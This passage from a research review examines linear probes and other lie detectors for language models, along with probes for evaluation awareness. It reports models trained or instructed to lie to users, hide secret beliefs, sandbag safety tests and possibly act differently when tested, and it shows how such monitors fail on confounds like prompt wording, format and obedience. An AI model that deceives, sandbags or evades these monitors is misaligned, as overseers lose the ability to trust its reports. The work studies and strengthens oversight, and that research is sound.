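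| Secret bit | User | True answer | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers fit a truth probe only on ally trials, because they expect honest answers there. On every ally trial, the true answer is also the prescribed answer. A "prescribed-answer probe" would therefore have the same inputs and labels as the "truth probe", and fitting it would produce the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Held-out ally trials can't reveal which property the probe detects, just as more pictures of the same kind couldn't show whether a network had learned the shape or the location of the stars.

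On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. Scored as a truth probe, it has

AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ · P(s₁ = s₀)

When the bit is 0, the prescribed answer is 1, so those trials become the positive cases for the other label:

AUROC(prescribed) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ · P(s₀ = s₁)

Adding the two gives

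P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀) = 1

because one of the three must happen. This holds for any model and any probe. A score of 0.1 for truth is a score of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, so a result far below chance is evidence of a strong signal, not of missing information.

Jayabahu trained some models to play the game by rewarding the right behaviour, and instructed others to lie to rivals. To address the aliasing, Jayabahu fitted a second probe on ally and rival trials together, always labelled with the true bit. The table gives each probe's AUROC for truth on held-out rival trials, at the model's final layer.

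| Model | Lies to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

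The first row is the clearest case. A second linear probe read the truth from the final layer without error, so the first probe's 0.006 doesn't show that training erased it there. The second probe can't have succeeded by detecting whether the user was a rival, because the user was a rival in every trial of this test.

The last two models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which is a lie about half the time. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, but the ally-fitted probes ranked the trials mostly correctly. Aliasing therefore doesn't determine how a probe will behave on new trials. These cases also suggest that the inverted probes may have tracked the answer the model was about to give, not the one the game prescribed. Those answers are identical when a model plays without errors, and Jayabahu doesn't report how the probes compare with each answer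 on the model's errors, which could distinguish the two explanations.

The failures on negated sentences are closely related. Jayabahu cites a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues, which found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a feature that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Training on negated statements as well separated the two, much as adding rival trials did here.

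### Refitting the probe for each prompt

Researchers who compare prompts or stages of training often fit a new probe for each one. Any difference in scores may then come from either the activations or the probe. Jayabahu tested this with one instructed Llama-3.1-8B model and 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. In this version of the game, the model answered with the bit itself.

Jayabahu fitted a separate probe on the ally trials for each wording, and these probes' AUROCs for truth on the rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The low scores don't show that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth, because a probe fitted on one reference wording, then frozen and applied to the other 14, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials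 were 0.080 and 0.986. Truth was easy to read from those activations, but the refitted probe used a direction that happened to reverse it on the rival trials.

The model's lying rate did not explain the refitted probes' scores. Under two of the wordings, it lied to rivals almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5% of the time), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

However, a frozen probe can miss information that has moved to another direction. In a harder version of the game, where the model had to work out the bit, a probe frozen from the original version scored as low as 0.282, while a refitted one reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both scores.

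### How far the result goes

In the main experiments the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. The harder version of the game tests this by making the model work out the bit. The prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first queue holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Other probes could already read perfectly which quantity was larger and which way the rule went at layers 8 and 16, where the probe for the bit was still at chance. This suggests that the model had computed the answer by the later layers, and that the linear probe had not worked it out from those two facts.

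But the models that had to infer the bit did not lie reliably. In one run, Gemma lied to rivals on 54.5% of trials and gave allies the right answer on only 73.3%. Three attempts to train models with rewards on this version failed. Nobody has therefore shown that a probe fitted on ally trials scores near zero when the model has been trained with rewards to lie every time and has to infer the truth.

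The probe fitted on both contexts also had about twice as much training data as the other, at 700 examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare the two with equal numbers of examples. The score of 1.000 shows that the bit was decodable, but some of the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than from separating the labels.

It also doesn't show that the model used the direction the probe found. Adding that direction to the activations of the rewarded Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was larger than the typical activation vector. In the instructed Gemma model, the direction from the ally-fitted probe changed answers more than the direction from the better truth probe did. But Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, so it may have pushed the model towards answering "1" whether or not 1 was true.

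The remedy also requires examples of the model lying, labelled with the truth. People monitoring a model they have not yet caught lying may have no such examples. Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly could miss some deception, because some models reliably mislead without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) reports in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

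## Lie detectors under tests built to separate confounds

Researchers lack labelled examples of the lies they most want to catch, so they train a detector on other lies and hope it will also work on the ones they care about. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They fitted linear probes to the activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using very simple examples of honesty and deception. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging).

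The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still called this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

### From simple examples to realistic ones

One of their training sets consists of replies to short role-playing scenarios. The other uses pairs of instructions, which *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Each factual statement appears twice in identical words, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the activations over the statement. It skips the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) so that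 it can't simply learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

In this training set, the examples labelled "deceptive" are exactly those in which the model was told to act deceptively. The insider-trading test separates deception from the instruction to deceive by having the model play a trading bot that nobody has told to lie. The model receives a tip, may trade on it, and then has to answer its boss's questions. A probe that responded only to the wording of the training instructions should have failed this test.

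Two later findings make the result look less secure. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented the probe and found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the chat samples, when it should have averaged the scores within each response first. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%, but didn't affect the AUROCs.

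Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe trained with the original pair scored 0.374, while one trained with a pair about lying under pressure scored 0.697. The researchers recommend building separate probes for separate kinds of deception. However, they picked the best of many pairs for each dataset by its score on that same dataset, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

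*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a more favourable result for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the "spontaneous" scenarios, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, and one trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception. A probe that read only the last token of the spontaneous prompts, before the reply began, scored only 0.604. The prompts therefore contained little that a linear probe could use at that position, and the successful probes must have used something in the replies. They could still have relied on the wording, since another language model had labelled the replies as honest or deceptive by reading them.

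Luikham also steered the model. Subtracting a deception direction turned 86% to 97% of fabricated answers into honest ones, compared with an average of 35% for random directions, though there were few fabricated answers to test. This shows that the directions can influence deception, but not that the model uses the information the best probes read, because the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the spontaneous probe had found almost nothing.

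### One prompt for true and false replies

Many lie-detection datasets use one system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) for honest replies and another for lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well probes perform when the label can no longer be inferred from the prompt.

They wrote system prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They put 1,486 questions to three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said it was real and the "staunch conspiracy theorist" said the government had filmed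 it in Hollywood. A person checked that every pair of answers disagreed in this way.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant, even when the reply suits the persona. They reason that a false answer misleads the user whatever caused it. A probe passes if it ranks true replies above false ones.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. When they kept each reply with the prompt that produced it, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But a probe could get a perfect score this way by recognising the prompt, so they then placed both replies after the persona's prompt, as if the model had given either answer in character. The score of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

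Besides hiding the label, this shared prompt makes the false reply the one that follows the instruction to play the persona. The false reply is also usually the more likely text, because the model produced it in that context, whereas the true reply was more likely in 83% of pairs in the original arrangement. As with the reversed photographs in the glasses example, the confound now predicts the wrong class, so a score below 0.5 suggests that a probe relied on the reversed cues more than on truth.

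Pasting in a reply that the model would not have written could also make a probe fail. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both replies after the helpful-assistant prompt. The instruction-pair probe recovered to 0.819, and seven of the nine earlier versions did better under this prompt than under the persona's. Unfamiliar text alone therefore can't explain the failures.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

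Von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets to test which cues the probes used. Each dataset reverses the usual pairing between the true answer and one suspected confound.

The likelihood test is a question game in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing. The model first sees 16 rounds, nearly all answered falsely. By the last round, it assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every example, and the true answer gets about 1%.

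In the persona-belief test, the system prompt describes someone with a private false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so a true answer doesn't break any instruction. A probe that scores answers by how well they match Nora's belief will rank 13 above 42.

In the compliance test, a question such as "What is 7+6?" must be answered in square brackets. The two candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but properly formatted. Other examples require round brackets, so the probe can't succeed by always scoring one bracket shape higher.

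The table gives AUROCs for truth, for Llama unless the row names another model. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe uses the activations where the model answers the question "Did you lie?". Cundy and Gleave's "same-prompt" probe was trained on truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts. The "simple facts" probe was trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, with their negations.

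| Probe | Each reply under its own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Same-prompt replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
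| Simple facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Follow-up question, Gemma 4 | 1.000 | 0.171 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

The most striking scores are in the compliance column. Every true answer in that dataset breaks the formatting rule and every false one obeys it, so a score of 0.170 for detecting truth is equivalent to 0.830 for detecting obedience. Eight of the nine earlier versions scored below 0.4 on this dataset with Llama. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked the persona replies mostly backwards (0.196), so it is no better as a truth detector.

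An answer in the wrong brackets is also unlikely text, so a low compliance score could reflect likelihood rather than compliance. The likelihood test makes this implausible for the follow-up and simple-facts probes. Both scored 1.000 when truth and likelihood were opposed, but they scored 0.141 and 0.105, respectively, when truth and formatting were opposed. However, the likelihood test's prompts state the factually correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could pass by checking whether the reply matches the prompt.

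The same-prompt probe kept its score under the shared persona prompt, as expected, since the prompt never reveals the label in its training data. But it scored only 0.032 for compliance on Llama, while a probe trained on the same dataset scored 0.989 on Gemma 3. What a probe learns therefore depends on the model as well as the training data, so researchers can't determine it from the data alone.

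### A probe trained to ignore obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe. They started with the simple-facts recipe, added statements about chemical symbols, and made a third of the training examples "forced-opposite" questions. For example, the system prompt says to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supplied both answers and labelled "Yes" as honest. The obedient answer, "No", is false, but the model gives it more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

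A probe that used compliance as its cue for truth would classify the other two-thirds of the training data correctly and this third incorrectly, so training pushes the probe towards another cue. The same applies to likelihood. The new probe was therefore expected to pass the compliance and likelihood tests, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Its perfect scores show that the training worked as designed, but they are weak evidence that the probe found a general sign of lying.

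The persona replies are a better test because the probe's training data included none of them. A version without the chemical symbols scored 0.975 under the shared prompt, while the simple-facts probe scored 0.885, so the forced-opposite questions account for the improvement. On Gemma 4, the full version scored 0.988 and the simple-facts probe scored 0.215. These tests still reverse the same two cues that the training data reversed, so they don't show how well the probe would work with a different confound. Its lowest score was 0.693, on Gemma 3, for the persona of a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-known fictional worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one.

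The last row of the table shows why passing the three tests isn't enough. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on all three. On the persona replies, it scored 1.000 under their original prompts but 0.171 under the shared prompt. None of the three confounds, as tested, explains this drop, so von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably others still to be found.

The probe may be tracking the persona's own answer to the follow-up question. A model playing a flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round might treat "Did you lie?" as a question about the flat-earther's beliefs. The persona-belief test might not reveal this, because it mentions Nora's private opinion without asking the model to play someone who would defend it. Comparing the probe's scores with the model's yes/no answers would help test this explanation.

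### Authorship, telling words and style

Some detectors have learned cues that are much less related to truth than obedience is. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that look for sandbagging in text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a passage). When the evaluation mixed text from different models, a detector caught 89% of the sandbagging. When the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, it caught 2%. It had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, much as a classifier for criminal faces could learn to recognise police photographs.

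Lin and colleagues confirmed this with a negative control in which both models were honest. The detectors could still tell the two sets of text apart. Another method, which checks whether a model's behaviour is consistent across contexts, caught 67% of the sandbagging in these data with 5% false alarms.

A probe may also rely on explicit wording, such as a system prompt that says to underperform or written reasoning in which the model mentions doing so. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that filtering out such tokens lowered AUROCs by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. For sandbagging, probes scored 0.51 on these models, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. This second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because training could have changed the models' activations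 in other ways, so the filtering experiments are more direct evidence.

A probe can also respond to the words of the lie. The benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models produced, divided into seven datasets. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's own instruction-pair probe scores 0.12 on Llama's lies in this dataset. A probe trained in the same way on the model's middle layer ranks these lies well but flags none at the benchmark's threshold.

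Good ranking on that dataset is also less impressive than it sounds, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most of its honest replies are not. Sorting replies by whether they contain a denial, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded identically: "I do not know the answer." They tested directions computed from the difference between the model's average activations in deceptive and honest roles. At Llama's middle layer, these directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions might.

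They then looked for a sign of knowledge instead. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The difference in average activations between the two groups gave a direction that separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the benchmark's four models, and narrowly on a third. The identical denials can't explain this success, but the questions might, because a text classifier could tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. On a later set of matched questions, the classifier was right 86% of the time, and a direction built from that set met all 11 criteria the researchers had set in advance.

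*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. On Gemma 3 models, probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the writing style changed. Probes trained on varied styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen, which suggests that the problem was narrow training data, not a limit of probes themselves. However, this fix applies only to style. The study also found that probes failed to transfer between domains of deception, and changing the layer did not explain the failure.

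### Asking a model whether it lied

A large model can sometimes detect lies without any special training. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings designed to make models lie. When they simply asked the open model Qwen3-235B whether a transcript contained a lie, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. Models generally did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves.

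Some of this success may come from reading the transcript. In one group of scenarios, the system prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, which Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge makes detection trivial for anyone who can see the prompt. The labels also came from another model, GPT-5, which was given the same transcripts and extra information. Two capable models may label the same statements as lies because they look like lies, without either having evidence of what the model in the transcript believed.

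Further training helped much less than the researchers had hoped. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" and raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On new types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. A detector trained on models that falsely claimed they couldn't read pictures made of text characters worked well on models that deliberately played chess badly, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity between settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie.

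### What counts as a lie

About a quarter of the labels in that study changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such uncertainty about labels is the main obstacle in the field. They study strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic, researchers have to know something about the model's beliefs and goals, but they can usually observe only its behaviour.

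Smith and colleagues compare this to deception in animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice seems closer to the dog than the poker player. If researchers label those answers as strategic deception, a detector that correctly does not flag learned responses will appear to fail.

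Role-play causes a different difficulty. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, a secret-service agent hides a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its "ramrod straight" posture. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model that writes like this is trying to deceive anyone. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

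A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it usually kept to that identity even after they invited it to stop role-playing. They think the prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake. The reply of von Klinski's flat-earther is ambiguous in the same way. Defining lies by the default assistant's beliefs makes the labels consistent, but a low score on those labels shows only that a probe doesn't track those beliefs. The probe may still be accurately detecting the persona's beliefs.

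A simpler target would be any statement the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues find this promising and suggest it would also catch strategic deception, since a monitor could ask follow-up questions and check the answers. Berger disputes this because true statements can also mislead. In his tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a truth probe flagged 84% of lies but only 54% of misleading statements that were not false. Training the probe on short dialogues raised detection of these misleading statements to 74% and cut false alarms on honest statements from 23% to 7%.

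### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tried to make sure that their test models believed the opposite of what the models said. Researchers often study lying with "model organisms", which are models they have trained to misbehave. But a model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

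They therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. Some, for example, secretly believed that the user was a woman and denied this belief when asked. To check that the belief was present, they discarded any response whose written reasoning gave no clear sign of it. They also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman might use the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. In tests of this kind, their better base model followed its secret belief about the user's gender 78% of the time, while a comparable model from Liars' Bench did so 49% of the time.

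On ordinary prompted lies across 31 open models, all four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Three of them did much worse on the models trained to keep secrets. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
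| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked the trained lies equally well, and their AUROC of 0.75 means that both still had some signal. Their balanced accuracy differed because of the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat. To find out whether training had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave a model without that training the same gender secret in its system prompt. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, so training probably did make the lies harder for it to detect. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.50 even there, so its problem was with this kind of lie.

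In the tests on prompted lies, honest replies came after prompts that encouraged honesty and lies came after prompts that encouraged lying, so a detector could score well by recognizing the prompt. The fourth detector, a language model that read the transcript without the system prompt, scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason in writing. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.84, but it may have detected either the lie or traces of an instruction that the fourth detector was not shown. More capable models might also encode such instructions more clearly, which would produce the same rise in scores with capability. Placing true and false replies after the same prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did, would test whether the probe relies on the instruction.

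The transcript reader did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because of how Cooney and colleagues had verified the models' beliefs. They kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the secret belief, and this detector could read that reasoning. They see no easy way around the problem, because researchers must establish what a model believes before they can prove it is lying, and establishing that is itself a form of lie detection. Their test set can therefore contain only lies that at least one method can already detect.

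## Does a model know it is being tested, or recognise the format of a test?

Gemini's guess that a safety researcher had written its role-play prompts suggests that models can sometimes recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that can tell tests from deployment (ordinary use by real people) might behave better in tests, which would make the results a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Asking a model "Is this a test?" is an awkward way to measure evaluation awareness because the question itself suggests a test, so several teams have looked for it in models' activations. The obvious confound is format, since test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems, and users' requests usually aren't.

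### The original probe and a scaling law

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation? (A) Yes (B) No". They ran each question through the model once with the answer that fits a test and once with the answer that fits deployment, and recorded the activations at the answer letter. The probe's direction v is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, scaled to length 1. To score a new prompt, they measured how far each token's activations lay along v and averaged the results.

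Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as tests and half as deployment. Its AUROC was 0.816 at the best of the model's 80 layers. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned a meaningful feature and was not merely exploiting spurious correlations. The probe also classified all the prompts in an insider-trading test as test-like, and 94% of those in a sandbagging test.

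Two of Nguyen and colleagues' other results are less encouraging. First, the probe tended to mistake users' requests for tests when the requests resembled benchmark maths problems, such as finding the least common values in a list. Second, when they told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%, and steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a short text about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. But because the model had been told to underperform, it did not need to detect whether it was being tested.

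Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the score

score = max over layers ℓ of |AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5|

which treats a reversed ranking as no worse than a correct one. The score rose with model size, roughly following a power law, and they suggested using this trend to forecast the behaviour of larger models. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend, citing reports that those models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them and found no such law. The AUROC went up and down with size in Qwen 2.5, and fell from 0.756 to 0.586 between the smallest and largest Gemma 2 models.

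### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two explanations with a crossed design, which pairs each context (evaluation or deployment) with each format (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks, and the casual ones came from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogues. The casual deployment prompts were requests from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems to produce the deployment prompts in benchmark format.

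The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" from activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from the first and third kinds of prompt, as in earlier work.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
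| First turns of MuTual dialogues | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests, rewritten | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format in both cases where format and context disagreed. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the training prompts. A formal tone can't explain it either, because when DeepSeek made the requests sound academic without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

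However, the model can't see where a prompt came from. If a request arrives as a question with four lettered options, it is reasonable to guess that it is a test, even if a user originally wrote it. The 94.5% therefore shows that the probe responds to format, but it doesn't show that the model fails to infer a test from the format. The dialogues are ambiguous too, because Devbunova used only the opening turn, without the question that makes the full item a test, and describes this as an approximation.

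### What the retrained probe may have learned

Training on all four kinds of prompt seems to repair the probe. But every conversational test item came from MuTual, and every deployment prompt originally came from ShareGPT, so the new probe may have learned to recognise the sources. It could distinguish MuTual from ShareGPT by subject or by MuTual's shorter turns, and real benchmark questions from the rewritten requests by DeepSeek's style. The held-out prompts came from the same sources, so they would not expose either shortcut. This explanation is inferred from how the dataset was made. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the data are proxies but does not discuss it.

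Two other results fit the inference. The retrained probe classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although all of them are test items. The model may have treated them as real harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could classify the prompts in Devbunova's dataset themselves. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491. A model doesn't always express what a probe can decode, but these scores are far below the probe's near-perfect results.

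A direct check would be to leave MuTual out of training and test the probe on conversational test items from another dataset. As a negative control, researchers could also regroup the existing data, putting the benchmark questions with the casual requests and the dialogues with the rewritten requests. This split corresponds to neither context nor format, so if a linear probe learned it as well as it learned "context", its success on "context" would be weak evidence that the model represents that concept.

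### Thirty-six wordings

A probe's direction depends on the prompts used to define it, even when the test data is clean. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six introductions that announce an evaluation and six that describe deployment, then combined them in every possible way to make 36 pairs. The task text was the same in every pair, so only the wording of the introductions could change the direction. Noël then scored the 36 directions on the SAD prompts, using the same measure as Chaudhary and colleagues.

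The table shows three of the pairs for four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three use the same evaluation text, which says that human supervisors are watching a trial. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
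| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first text would report that awareness grows with model size, while one who chose the third would report that it shrinks. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek both published values within this range, so differences in wording could explain their disagreement, though the two studies also tested different models.

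Four models are very few for a correlation, so we would expect some of these values to be noise. To check, Noël split the SAD prompts in half at random and calculated each pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends agreed well, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set, so most of the variation between pairs comes from the wording rather than the choice of test items. Both positive and negative trends also appeared among six Qwen3 models and among four OLMo-2 models.

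The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

### Why more test items don't help

Noël also calculated how much of the variation in the Qwen2.5 scores came from each part of the design. Only 0.8% came from stable differences between the models. Much more came from the interaction between model and wording, which means the models' ranking changed with the wording. For example, in the table above, the smallest model has the highest score with the private-chat text and the lowest of the four with the agent text.

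Suppose a researcher uses only the private-chat text and adds thousands of test items. This gives a more precise estimate of how the models rank with that text, but no information about how they would rank with another. The formula for the reliability of a comparison between models makes the same point:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance due to the models, W is the variance due to the interaction of model and wording, I is that due to the interaction of model and test items, and R is the remaining error. The researcher averages over k wordings and n sets of items. A reliability of 1 means that scores differ only because of stable differences between models. Increasing n shrinks the last two terms but does not change W/k, and W was 13.4 times as large as I.

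With one wording and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings, with the items in Noël's design, would raise it to 0.541. Researchers would then need more items to raise it further, because the item term would be the main remaining error.

Noël estimates that about nine wordings would give a reliability of 0.80, a conventional standard, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. The measured differences between the Qwen2.5 models were smaller. Nine is a rough guide, because these figures come from four models and a deliberately varied set of texts, and the reliability differed for the other two families, but the case for using several wordings doesn't depend on the exact number.

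### A direction with no content

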